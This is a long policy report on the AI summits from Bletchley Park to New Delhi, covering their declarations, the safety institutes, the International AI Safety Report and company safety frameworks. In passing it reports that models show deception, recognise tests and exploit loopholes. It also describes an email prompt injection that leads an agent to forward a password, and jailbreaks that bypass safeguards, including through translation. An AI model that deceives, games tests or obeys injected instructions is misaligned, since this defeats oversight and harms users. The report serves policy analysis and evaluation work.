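In the Lords debate in April, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the government was going backwards after hosting Bletchley Park and signing in Seoul. Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not", and cited the AI Security Institute, which tests new models, publishes its methods and works with similar bodies abroad. This was a reasonable answer to the charge that Britain had abandoned safety work, but it did not address Full Fact's complaint, because testing powerful models is a poor substitute for a policy on misinformation.

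UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, thought the government had made the right decision. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy, and "cautiously" welcomed the refusal because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. His reasons are hard to reconcile with the government's position, because ministers had joined the coalition on sustainability and denied that the decision was about the United States.

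Critics of the American position focused more on the speech than on the refusal to sign. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the American digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said the stakes were too high to "shrug off the risks" when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, and asked who would benefit if there were none, "eight billionaires or the other eight billion people". Both were concerned about harms that existing systems can cause, the kind Kamala Harris had wanted the Bletchley Park summit to take seriously.

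Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, thought everyone was paying too much attention to the document. He had been to many government events that produced "statements and handshakes and warm words", and thought the ones that mattered produced institutions and money. He considered the foundation for public-interest AI and the coalition on sustainability more important than the list of signatories. Britain had joined the coalition, so by his standard its refusal to sign was a smaller break with the summit than it appeared in the headlines.

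### Why the number of signatories varies

Reports of how many countries signed range from 57 to more than 60, mostly because some count the Vatican and the two regional organisations as countries, and because a few governments joined after the first list came out.

The Jersey Evening Post reported that 57 countries signed, plus the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. Figueiredo and Hersey reported 58 countries and the two organisations, as did The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). These counts agree if the 58th country is the Vatican, and both total 60 signatories, the figure in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. Some journalists then reported 60 countries instead of 60 signatories. The Law Gazette seems to have counted 60 national governments and then added the EU and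 the African Union, which would count those two twice.

The first list was provisional, and Climate Action later counted 63 signatories, 61 of them countries. Computer Weekly and ITPro also reported 61 countries, while CSIS reported 61 countries and regional blocs combined. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories, including the Vatican. Either one more government had joined by then, or HCAMag had counted the Vatican twice. The safest figures are 58 countries and two regional organisations for the closing day, and 61 countries for the days after.

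Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign by the end of the summit, but he did not name them. A country's absence from the list of signatories is weak evidence that it refused, because its government may not have attended or may have been slow to get approval at home.

### How far the refusals were about safety

The statement that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris contained no duty to test models, set thresholds or prepare for loss of control, so refusing to sign it did not mean rejecting any such duty. Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), overstated the statement's safety content.

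The American government turned against the safety agenda in Vance's speech in Paris. He told the other governments that their attention to safety was a mistake and that the United States would put opportunity first. He would have delivered the same message if his country had signed. If the report in The Times was correct, American negotiators also tried to keep existential risk out of the text, which is stronger evidence of their attitude than the decision not to sign. But the speech shows that the administration still cared about some of the dangers of AI, at least those it could blame on a foreign adversary.

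Britain's refusal is weak evidence that it had turned away from safety. The government said it wanted more on national security, which overlaps with the misuse of frontier models, and Vallance promised that Britain would be an "active and eager participant" in future summits. A year later both Britain and the United States endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. But the British government never publicly asked for the missing commitments on severe risk, and it would not spell out its complaint about "harder questions", which left other governments little to respond to.

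## What became of the safety work the first summits began

By the end of the Paris summit, three products of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits were no longer on the leaders' agenda: Yoshua Bengio's report on the science of AI risk, the government institutes that test models, and the companies' promises about severe risks. Most of this work continued elsewhere. Bengio's group kept publishing, the institutes kept testing, some under new names, and twelve companies wrote safety frameworks, although several have since weakened theirs. Ministers in Seoul also announced a plan for shared risk thresholds, but there is no record that governments had agreed on any by December 2026.

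### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's group has published two full editions of its report, an interim version and two updates.

| Publication | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024, presented in Seoul | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit | The same, with a wide range of risks that included bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |
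| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for biological, cyber and oversight risks |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit | Risks that arise from the most capable models |

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was already behind the technology when it came out. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better in tests than any earlier model on hard problems in programming and science. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had improved since the experts made their assessments. In autumn 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) gave this rapid progress as the reason for publishing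 updates between editions. British MPs had feared in 2023 that the report would be out of date on arrival. They were right, but slow approval was not the cause, since governments do not approve the text.

While the summits were taking on more subjects, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition of the report to concentrate on "emerging risks" from frontier models. They cited the Bletchley Declaration in support of this focus and said they wanted to complement the UN's new scientific panel, which presented its first report in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings (2026). The British organisers had similarly defended their narrow agenda in 2023 by pointing to other bodies that dealt with the remaining issues. The new edition is still somewhat wider than the British programme, with chapters on jobs and on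 people's growing dependence on AI.

The evidence had also changed since Anne Bouverot, the French organiser, dismissed the risk of systems escaping human control. Bengio, the chair, recalled in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and said he now saw early signs of deception and cheating in leading models. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a laboratory could miss a dangerous ability before release. This finding weakens the argument that governments can wait until tests reveal a problem, though it is not evidence that anyone has lost control of a model.

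### Did the United States withdraw its support?

The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as the press reported. For the 2025 edition, thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the expert panel, and the American member came from the Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries and the same three organisations. The United States is the only country on the first list that is missing from the second. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version.

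The United States seems to have decided late to leave the panel. The Second Key Update of November 2025 still mentioned a panel from 30 countries, so if the United States was the thirtieth, it left in the ten weeks or so before the new edition. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked why.

Backing the report commits a government to even less than a summit declaration does. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the scientists control all the content and make no policy recommendations. American officials therefore had no policy to object to, although they may have disliked some of the findings. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January, so a general dislike of multilateral projects is at least as likely an explanation.

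American experts and companies stayed involved after their government left. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, though OpenAI was not listed as a reviewer a year earlier. China stayed on the panel for both editions, even though it had endorsed none of the government texts in Seoul.

### How the summits used the report

Summit hosts have praised the report more than they have used it. The French and British ministers for AI wrote a joint foreword to the 2025 edition, calling it a foundation for important discussions in Paris and declaring that "safety brings trust". Two weeks later, the French organisers gave the report only a marginal place on the programme.

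In a 2026 foreword, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. He also tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data, which were India's themes for the summit. Bengio told Transformer that he didn't expect the New Delhi summit to produce treaties, but thought such meetings helped governments coordinate informally.

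The International AI Safety Report does not depend on any summit host's goodwill. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) states that the British government commissioned the report and that its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute. A French or Indian host can give the report little prominence but can't stop it. The report would be at risk, however, if the British government changed its mind.

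### New names for the safety institutes

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would no longer deal with algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. "Security" does not obviously cover work like the study of class bias that its researchers had presented at Bletchley Park, but it covers weapons and cyber-attacks, so the change, if anything, brought the institute closer to the first summit's agenda. The institute was still issuing warnings in December 2026, when the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that it had told British policymakers that the monitoring of AI models was falling behind the models themselves.

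The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* set out the new tasks:

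- to help companies develop voluntary standards on security, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the misuse of chemicals;
- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and hidden malicious behaviour;
- to resist what the administration considers excessive regulation by other governments.

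The first two tasks overlap considerably with what governments at Bletchley Park called misuse, and an American team that tests whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon is doing safety work, whatever the team is called. The list omits loss of control, except perhaps in foreign systems. The last task is unrelated to testing and is awkward for the centre's relations with its partners, several of which belong to the EU or are writing their own AI laws. The list as a whole resembles JD Vance's speech in Paris, which described the dangers of AI as coming mainly from foreign adversaries.

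The centre changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the change had little to do with the centre's work. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that scientists already use the term for an AI that surpasses people at every mental task.

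Other governments still favored the word "safety". Australia announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, with a budget of A$29.9 million over four years. Less than two weeks later, the international network that Australia belonged to removed "safety" from its name.

### A network for measurement

The network grew out of the annex to the Seoul Declaration. It began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined without having endorsed the annex, and Germany and Italy, which had endorsed it, were not among the founders.

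The International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" in its mission statement (2024). Its members aimed to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to minimise harm. In early December 2025 they met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the "re-focus" reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

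CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that the network's mandate changed along with its name. Its members now concentrate on how to measure what AI systems can do, and the description of their mission no longer includes suggesting solutions, which was part of it in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explained that shared methods would "build trust and support confident adoption", a purpose the French and Indian hosts could have endorsed. Measurement can serve safety, since judging whether a model is too dangerous to release requires measuring what it can do. But the new mandate covers tests of how well a model translates Swahili as well as tests of whether it can help someone make a virus.

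The more neutral name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, though none of the official accounts gives this as a reason. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still listed the country as a member six months after Lutnick removed "safety" from the American institute's name.

The institutes were testing models together before the change. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to carry out at least one joint safety test. In July 2025 the network ran an exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending emails or running code. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a harmless final answer can hide a harmful step. For example, an agent summarising someone's inbox might read an email with a hidden instruction to forward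 a password. It could forward the password and still write a perfect summary, so a tester has to check every step the agent takes.

The exercise was meant to work out how to run such tests, not to judge any particular model. The network has continued to work on testing methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reported on a later meeting in Seoul, after which the members published a document on best practice. This work is slow and technical, and the summits never had the staff or the time for it. It also does not cover what to do with a model that does badly.

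### Which companies published a safety framework

Published counts give only a range for how many signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments kept their promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025 and that the number had more than doubled during the year, so no more than five had one when the year began. In December, METR's list of frameworks still included only ten of the original 16 signatories, so at most ten can have met the deadline.

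| | Original 16 signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its own devices. Mistral, a French company, had not produced a framework ten months after the Paris summit. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one either. However, a Carnegie Endowment article discusses a separate set of Chinese promises, the AI Safety Commitments, which mirror those made in Seoul.

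Twelve of the 20 signatories produced frameworks, which is a poor record for a promise with a fixed date. The record looks better when judged by how many important developers are covered, because the twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

### What reviewers found in the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from established practice in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria by how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. Low scores were perhaps inevitable, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods and most of these documents were less than a year old. But a demanding standard seems fair, because most of the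 frameworks deal with models that might help someone make biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues reached a similar judgement in the 2026 edition. They called the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but found that the frameworks typically lacked explicit numerical thresholds. Outsiders rarely checked whether companies followed their own frameworks, and no standard audit existed. Malcolm Murray worked on both the scoring study and Bengio's report, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

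The frameworks also use the same words for different things, as these examples from the 2026 edition show.

| Company | Highest levels of risk | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | At High, add safeguards and security controls; at Critical, halt development until they meet a stricter standard |
| Meta | High, Critical | At High, do not release; at Critical, stop development |
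| Microsoft | High, Critical | Further review and precautions |
| Naver | High | Do not deploy |
| Nvidia | MR5, the top of a five-point scale | Detailed risk assessment, and approval by an independent committee |

Meta does not release a model it rates "High", while OpenAI can release a "High" model with safeguards. Each company defines "High" for itself, and OpenAI's definition may include less dangerous models, so OpenAI is not necessarily laxer. An outsider would have to compare the tests behind the labels to tell which company is more careful. Yi Zeng had this problem in mind in Seoul when he asked for thresholds that work together.

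The companies also differ on which risks to cover. Most include biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Only Naver and xAI list loss of control by name, though Google has a category for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere and Nvidia include unlawful discrimination, so the dispute over what safety should cover extends to the companies' own rules.

The most serious weakness is in the thresholds. Companies had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. The Second Key Update found no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking a model's abilities to real-world harm. Often the threshold was only implicit in the company's response. If a company delays a release, readers can infer that the model crossed a threshold, but they can't check in advance what that threshold was.

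### Promises weakened and strengthened

In July 2026, a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems came close to specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, but Semafor's reporting from February confirms at least one of the changes, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

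The Commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, so rewriting a framework does not in itself break the Seoul promise. Making a pause depend on competitors is harder to defend, because the promise to halt made no exception for competition. A promise that lapses under competition also does little to counter the commercial pressure that Matt Clifford had described to MPs.

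Companies have also done some of what they promised. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. They acted before they had proof of danger, in line with the Commitments. However, the Second Key Update found that, for major models in general, skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past the defences about half the time.

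The other improvement came from legislators. Bengio had said in Seoul that voluntary promises would need regulation alongside them, and a few places now have it. California requires large developers of frontier AI to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that quietly stops following its framework there may be breaking the law. New York has a similar law, and seven other states have introduced comparable bills, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The EU's AI Act has safety requirements for general-purpose models, with a code of practice on how to meet them.

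### The thresholds that governments never agreed

The Paris summit ended without the proposals for shared thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, and governments have not published an agreed set of thresholds since. In September 2025, 16 months after the ministers' statement, an event called AI Safety Connect was held during the UN General Assembly to encourage discussion of what global "red lines" for AI should be. Policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India spoke, as did people from the Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean safety institutes. Axios (2025) reported that no American officials spoke, and that Nicolas Miailhe, one of the organisers, wished the US government would be more publicly supportive.

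American reluctance explains much of this, because most of the companies that would have to observe such thresholds are American. But the plan had already lost its deadline when France left it out of the Paris programme, and no other host or government took charge of it.

The renamed network could supply part of what is missing. If several institutes agree on how to test whether a model helps untrained people with laboratory work on viruses, companies and governments can at least compare results. They would still have to decide how much help is too much. That depends on how much risk a society will accept in return for a model's benefits, and scientists can't settle it by measuring more carefully. California's law doesn't settle it either, because it leaves each developer to write its own framework.

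## New Delhi, February 2026: development, access and a text nearly everyone signed

India was the first developing country to host one of the summits, and its government wanted poorer countries to benefit more from AI. In December 2025 an Indian official said the world should judge the New Delhi summit by the lives it improved, not the number of declarations it produced (Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, 2025). NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) summed up India's aims as accessibility, affordability and global cooperation.

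Most other governments had reason to share these aims. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, as Fortune reported, so few companies elsewhere can train the most capable models. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), India aims to build AI services on its existing public digital systems and make them work across 22 languages. This strategy does not depend on catching up with the United States and China, and India could offer it to other developing countries as an example they could afford to follow.

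The government also opened the summit to the public. Brookings put attendance at 300,000, while *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, put it at more than 500,000 over five days. About 150 people had attended the first summit, at Bletchley Park. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, said the government wanted more people to hear leading thinkers on AI. The Brookings researchers, who attended, thought the summit was more of a trade show than a policy conference.

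### Seven themes and their voluntary initiatives

Indian officials organised the summit around seven themes, which they called "chakras", and attached at least one voluntary initiative to each. The table is based on the New Delhi Declaration as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Theme | What governments recognised | Attached initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Countries need affordable connectivity and access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
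| Economic growth and social good | Open-source and other accessible AI can help successful uses spread | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying uses that have worked elsewhere |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security helps people trust AI and benefit from it | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | Research infrastructure should be easier to get | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
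| Access for social empowerment | AI can help people reach knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Workers, officials and the public need AI skills | Guiding principles on reskilling, and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources makes efficiency important | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure |

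Through the Global AI Impact Commons, for example, an agency that had built a crop-advice service in one country could publish its design, and a ministry in another could adapt it instead of starting again. The Indian government released six collections of such examples at the summit, covering 170 uses of AI in fields such as health, farming and education.

Governments promised very little in support of these projects. In the declaration, they "take note of" most of them, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The Asia Group described the charter as "committing nations" to expand affordable access, but a country could endorse the declaration without joining the charter or any other initiative. The declaration also includes no money for computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his opening remarks to propose a $3 billion fund for AI, according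 to The Asia Group, but the declaration does not mention it.

### "Risk" and "safety" in the official text

Anda Bologa, a researcher at CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, wrote that the New Delhi Declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". The official text indeed contains neither word. It also omits "safe", which diplomats had used freely in Paris.

The New Delhi text lacks the usual words for AI's dangers and does not describe those dangers in other terms. Its passage on secure and trusted AI names no threat, such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons or loss of control, and does not distinguish the most capable models from others. The text also does not mention the safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report or any earlier summit. In Paris, governments had praised the work begun at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

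The signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They thus presented security mainly as a way to get people to use AI, an idea leaders had introduced in Seoul by describing safety as helping innovation. They also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". A government could cite that last phrase to support strict rules or almost none.

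Governments wrote in the declaration that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", so they called only for more study. This is even weaker than Bologa's version, which quoted them as saying that potential security aspects "remain important". She was right that the declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

The Trusted AI Commons is the part of the text closest to safety work. A country without its own testing institute could use the shared benchmarks to check a model before putting it into schools or hospitals. The benchmarks could also help detect severe risks, but only if contributors share tests for them.

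### How many governments endorsed it

The number of endorsers grew from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later, and the latest list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The two organisations had endorsed the text from the start, so four countries joined after the summit closed. CEPA reported "some 91 countries", which counts the two organisations as countries. Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU, which matches the 24 February total but leaves out the agricultural fund.

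This was more than the hosts had expected. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, had predicted at least 70 signatories, TIME reported. The signatories include China, all the G7 and EU countries, and pairs of enemies such as Russia and Ukraine or Iran and Israel.

Still, about 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly a quarter did not endorse the declaration. Only 12 endorsers are African, and they do not include Nigeria or South Africa. That is a small number for a text about spreading AI to poorer countries, though some African governments may not have attended or may have been slow to reply.

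### Why the United States signed this time

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation. He spoke on 20 February, the day before the declaration came out (AFP, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, Daily Tribune, 2026). He told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He welcomed the change in the summits' names, from safety to action to impact, but suspected that it was mostly "cosmetic" because many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

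He argued against a safety agenda much as JD Vance had in Paris. He said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thought governments had left unused for decades out of fear. The comparison supports his argument less than he thought, because most countries also accept international inspections of nuclear power.

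The next day the United States endorsed the declaration. A common explanation, correct but incomplete, is that the text was voluntary and respected national sovereignty, so it didn't require any American official to do anything differently. Governments promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", and described the charter on access to AI as respecting national laws.

But the Paris statement was also non-binding, and the United States refused it, so the voluntary nature of the New Delhi text can't explain the change by itself. The content explains it better. According to press reports, the Americans objected in Paris to language on inclusivity, diversity, the environment and the United Nations. None of these words appears in the New Delhi text. Governments discussed AI's demand for energy and natural resources, but only as a reason to build efficient systems, which also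 saves companies money.

India had settled this wording before the leaders arrived. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version except for small corrections and blanks for the number and names of the endorsers. The Americans had therefore very probably seen the text when Kratsios spoke, and must have thought it compatible with his speech. But the draft had already been revised, so it is unclear whether India removed anything at American request or never included it.

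The United States also promoted its own AI technology. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He advised governments to buy the best parts of the AI "stack" (the chips, data centres, models and software behind an AI service) while their own companies developed, rather than wait until they could build everything themselves. He said the best parts were American.

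The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed what Washington would do to help:

- include products from partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages;
- send technical volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps to help run public services that use AI;
- finance purchases through a new World Bank fund and several American agencies;
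- develop standards for secure AI agents that work with one another.

India's theme of wider access fitted this offer well. A government that wants affordable AI for its clinics and schools is a potential customer, and Kratsios named lack of money and lack of technical skill as the two extra obstacles facing developing countries. But his idea of sovereignty was narrower than some others' at the summit. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral AI, argued in his speech that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", Fortune reported. A country that buys an American-built data centre may own it, as Kratsios promised, but could still depend on American suppliers for new chips, updates or a licence to use the model. Mensch sells an alternative, so he also had a commercial interest. The declaration does not define sovereignty, so both men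 could accept it.

Relations with the host probably mattered as well. On the day of Kratsios's speech, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce dependence on China in chip and AI supply chains. According to The Asia Group, the two governments also announced an AI partnership in which each pledged to favour growth over restriction in its regulation. Refusing India's declaration a day later would have embarrassed a new partner for no gain. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said in NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between America and China. That view is harder to reconcile with India's membership of the alliance. The Asia Group thought India was hedging, because it had made mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia outside the alliance.

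Brookings thought the US signature might show that Washington was open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but some of the support offered for it is weak. When Kratsios called regulatory frameworks necessary, he was talking about winning the American public's trust, not about cooperating with other countries. He also urged governments not to join international efforts that are "purely symbolic". The New Delhi Declaration nearly fits that description, and neither he nor the White House mentioned it in their published statements about the summit.

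### Why Britain signed

Britain's decision to sign is harder to reconcile with its complaint in Paris that the text there lacked clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The New Delhi text is weaker on governance, since governments named no international body to do the work. Its security theme has a promising title but identifies no threat. If Britain had applied its two Paris objections strictly, it would have refused to sign this text too.

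The UK government is not known to have publicly explained why it signed. Before the summit, its *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) focused on jobs, growth and public services, which were also prominent in India's programme. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, wanted to unlock AI's benefits while "baking in robust and fair safety standards", Eastern Eye reported, but the declaration his government then endorsed contained no safety standards.

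The simplest explanation for Britain's signature is that it no longer had to choose between the host and the United States. Every other G7 country signed, so refusing would have isolated Britain from its closest allies. This explanation supports the view that American opposition influenced Britain's decision in Paris, although the growth agenda could also explain why it signed in New Delhi. Britain had little reason to expect that holding out would produce a stronger text, and other delegations were signing one that required nothing of them.

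### What AI companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The Asia Group named eleven signatories. Seven are large foreign developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket).

The companies first promised to study how people use AI and to publish anonymized, aggregated findings by the next summit. A company might report, for example, what share of its business customers use its model to write software and how this differs between Brazil and Germany. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, governments could use such evidence to prepare for AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Governments lack this information,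 and the companies have it. But each company chooses what to publish, and it has little reason to include figures that suggest its product harms workers.

In the second commitment, companies promised better tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures. They are to report progress on both commitments through existing channels, such as the OECD's reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process.

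All seven foreign companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to define a level of severe risk in advance and to withhold a model if they could not bring its risk below that level. The New Delhi commitments include no such level. A company that finds its model gives poor answers in Bengali can release it anyway and report that the tests have improved. The Seoul commitments still apply, but the Indian organisers did not use the summit to ask whether the companies had kept them.

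Fortune described the New Delhi promises as "safety commitments", which fits only in a broad sense. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had criticised the French agenda, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was more critical, saying that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were not in the official outcome.

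### The investment pledges

Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over the next two years, Fortune reported. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) quoted a higher figure from him, more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. These are company pledges, and many cover much longer periods than two years.

Two Indian groups made the largest investment pledges. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion for data centres by 2035. If both groups spread their spending evenly, they would invest a little over $50 billion of this $210 billion in the first two years, leaving other investors to provide about three-quarters of the $200 billion that Vaishnaw expected over that period.

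Some of the foreign money was not new. Microsoft's commitment of $50 billion by 2030 is for developing countries in general, and The Asia Group noted that the company had already made it. Google repeated an earlier promise of a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, and its new grant programmes totalled $60 million. A group led by the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put $600 million into Neysa, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI.

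These investments could ease India's shortage of computing power, but they do much less for the other developing countries at the summit. The Indian government's contributions were smaller but easier to direct towards people who can't pay market prices. The government allocated $1.1 billion to start-ups as the conference opened, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter, and planned to buy another 20,000 advanced chips.

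### Is access a condition of safety?

Bologa and Brakel both concluded that the official results had left out safety. A few weeks earlier, however, Vaishnaw had tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power in his foreword to the International AI Safety Report. On this view, a country can't protect its people from AI's failures if nobody has tested the technology in their languages or if the country can't test it independently.

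The argument about language is the best supported. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, pointed out that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and that many tests do not examine a model in the setting where people will use it. They gave the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. An English test of medical knowledge translated into an Indian language may contain hardly any of the questions that Indian patients ask about the disease, so a model could pass it and still give those patients bad advice.

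Better translation would not solve this. Bhatia and colleagues recommended that local experts and users help design the tests, and cited a project in which Indian community health workers told developers which terms patients use and how long they want answers to be. They also wanted independent researchers to run tests and companies to publish the results. The New Delhi commitment requires none of these steps, and Bhatia and colleagues warned that it could become a "mere box-checking exercise".

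Local testing matters for severe risks too, though advocates of access seldom make this point. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, but checks the refusals only in English. If the safeguard fails in Swahili, anyone anywhere with a translation program can bypass it. A company that took the second commitment seriously could test both its model's refusals and the quality of its answers in many languages.

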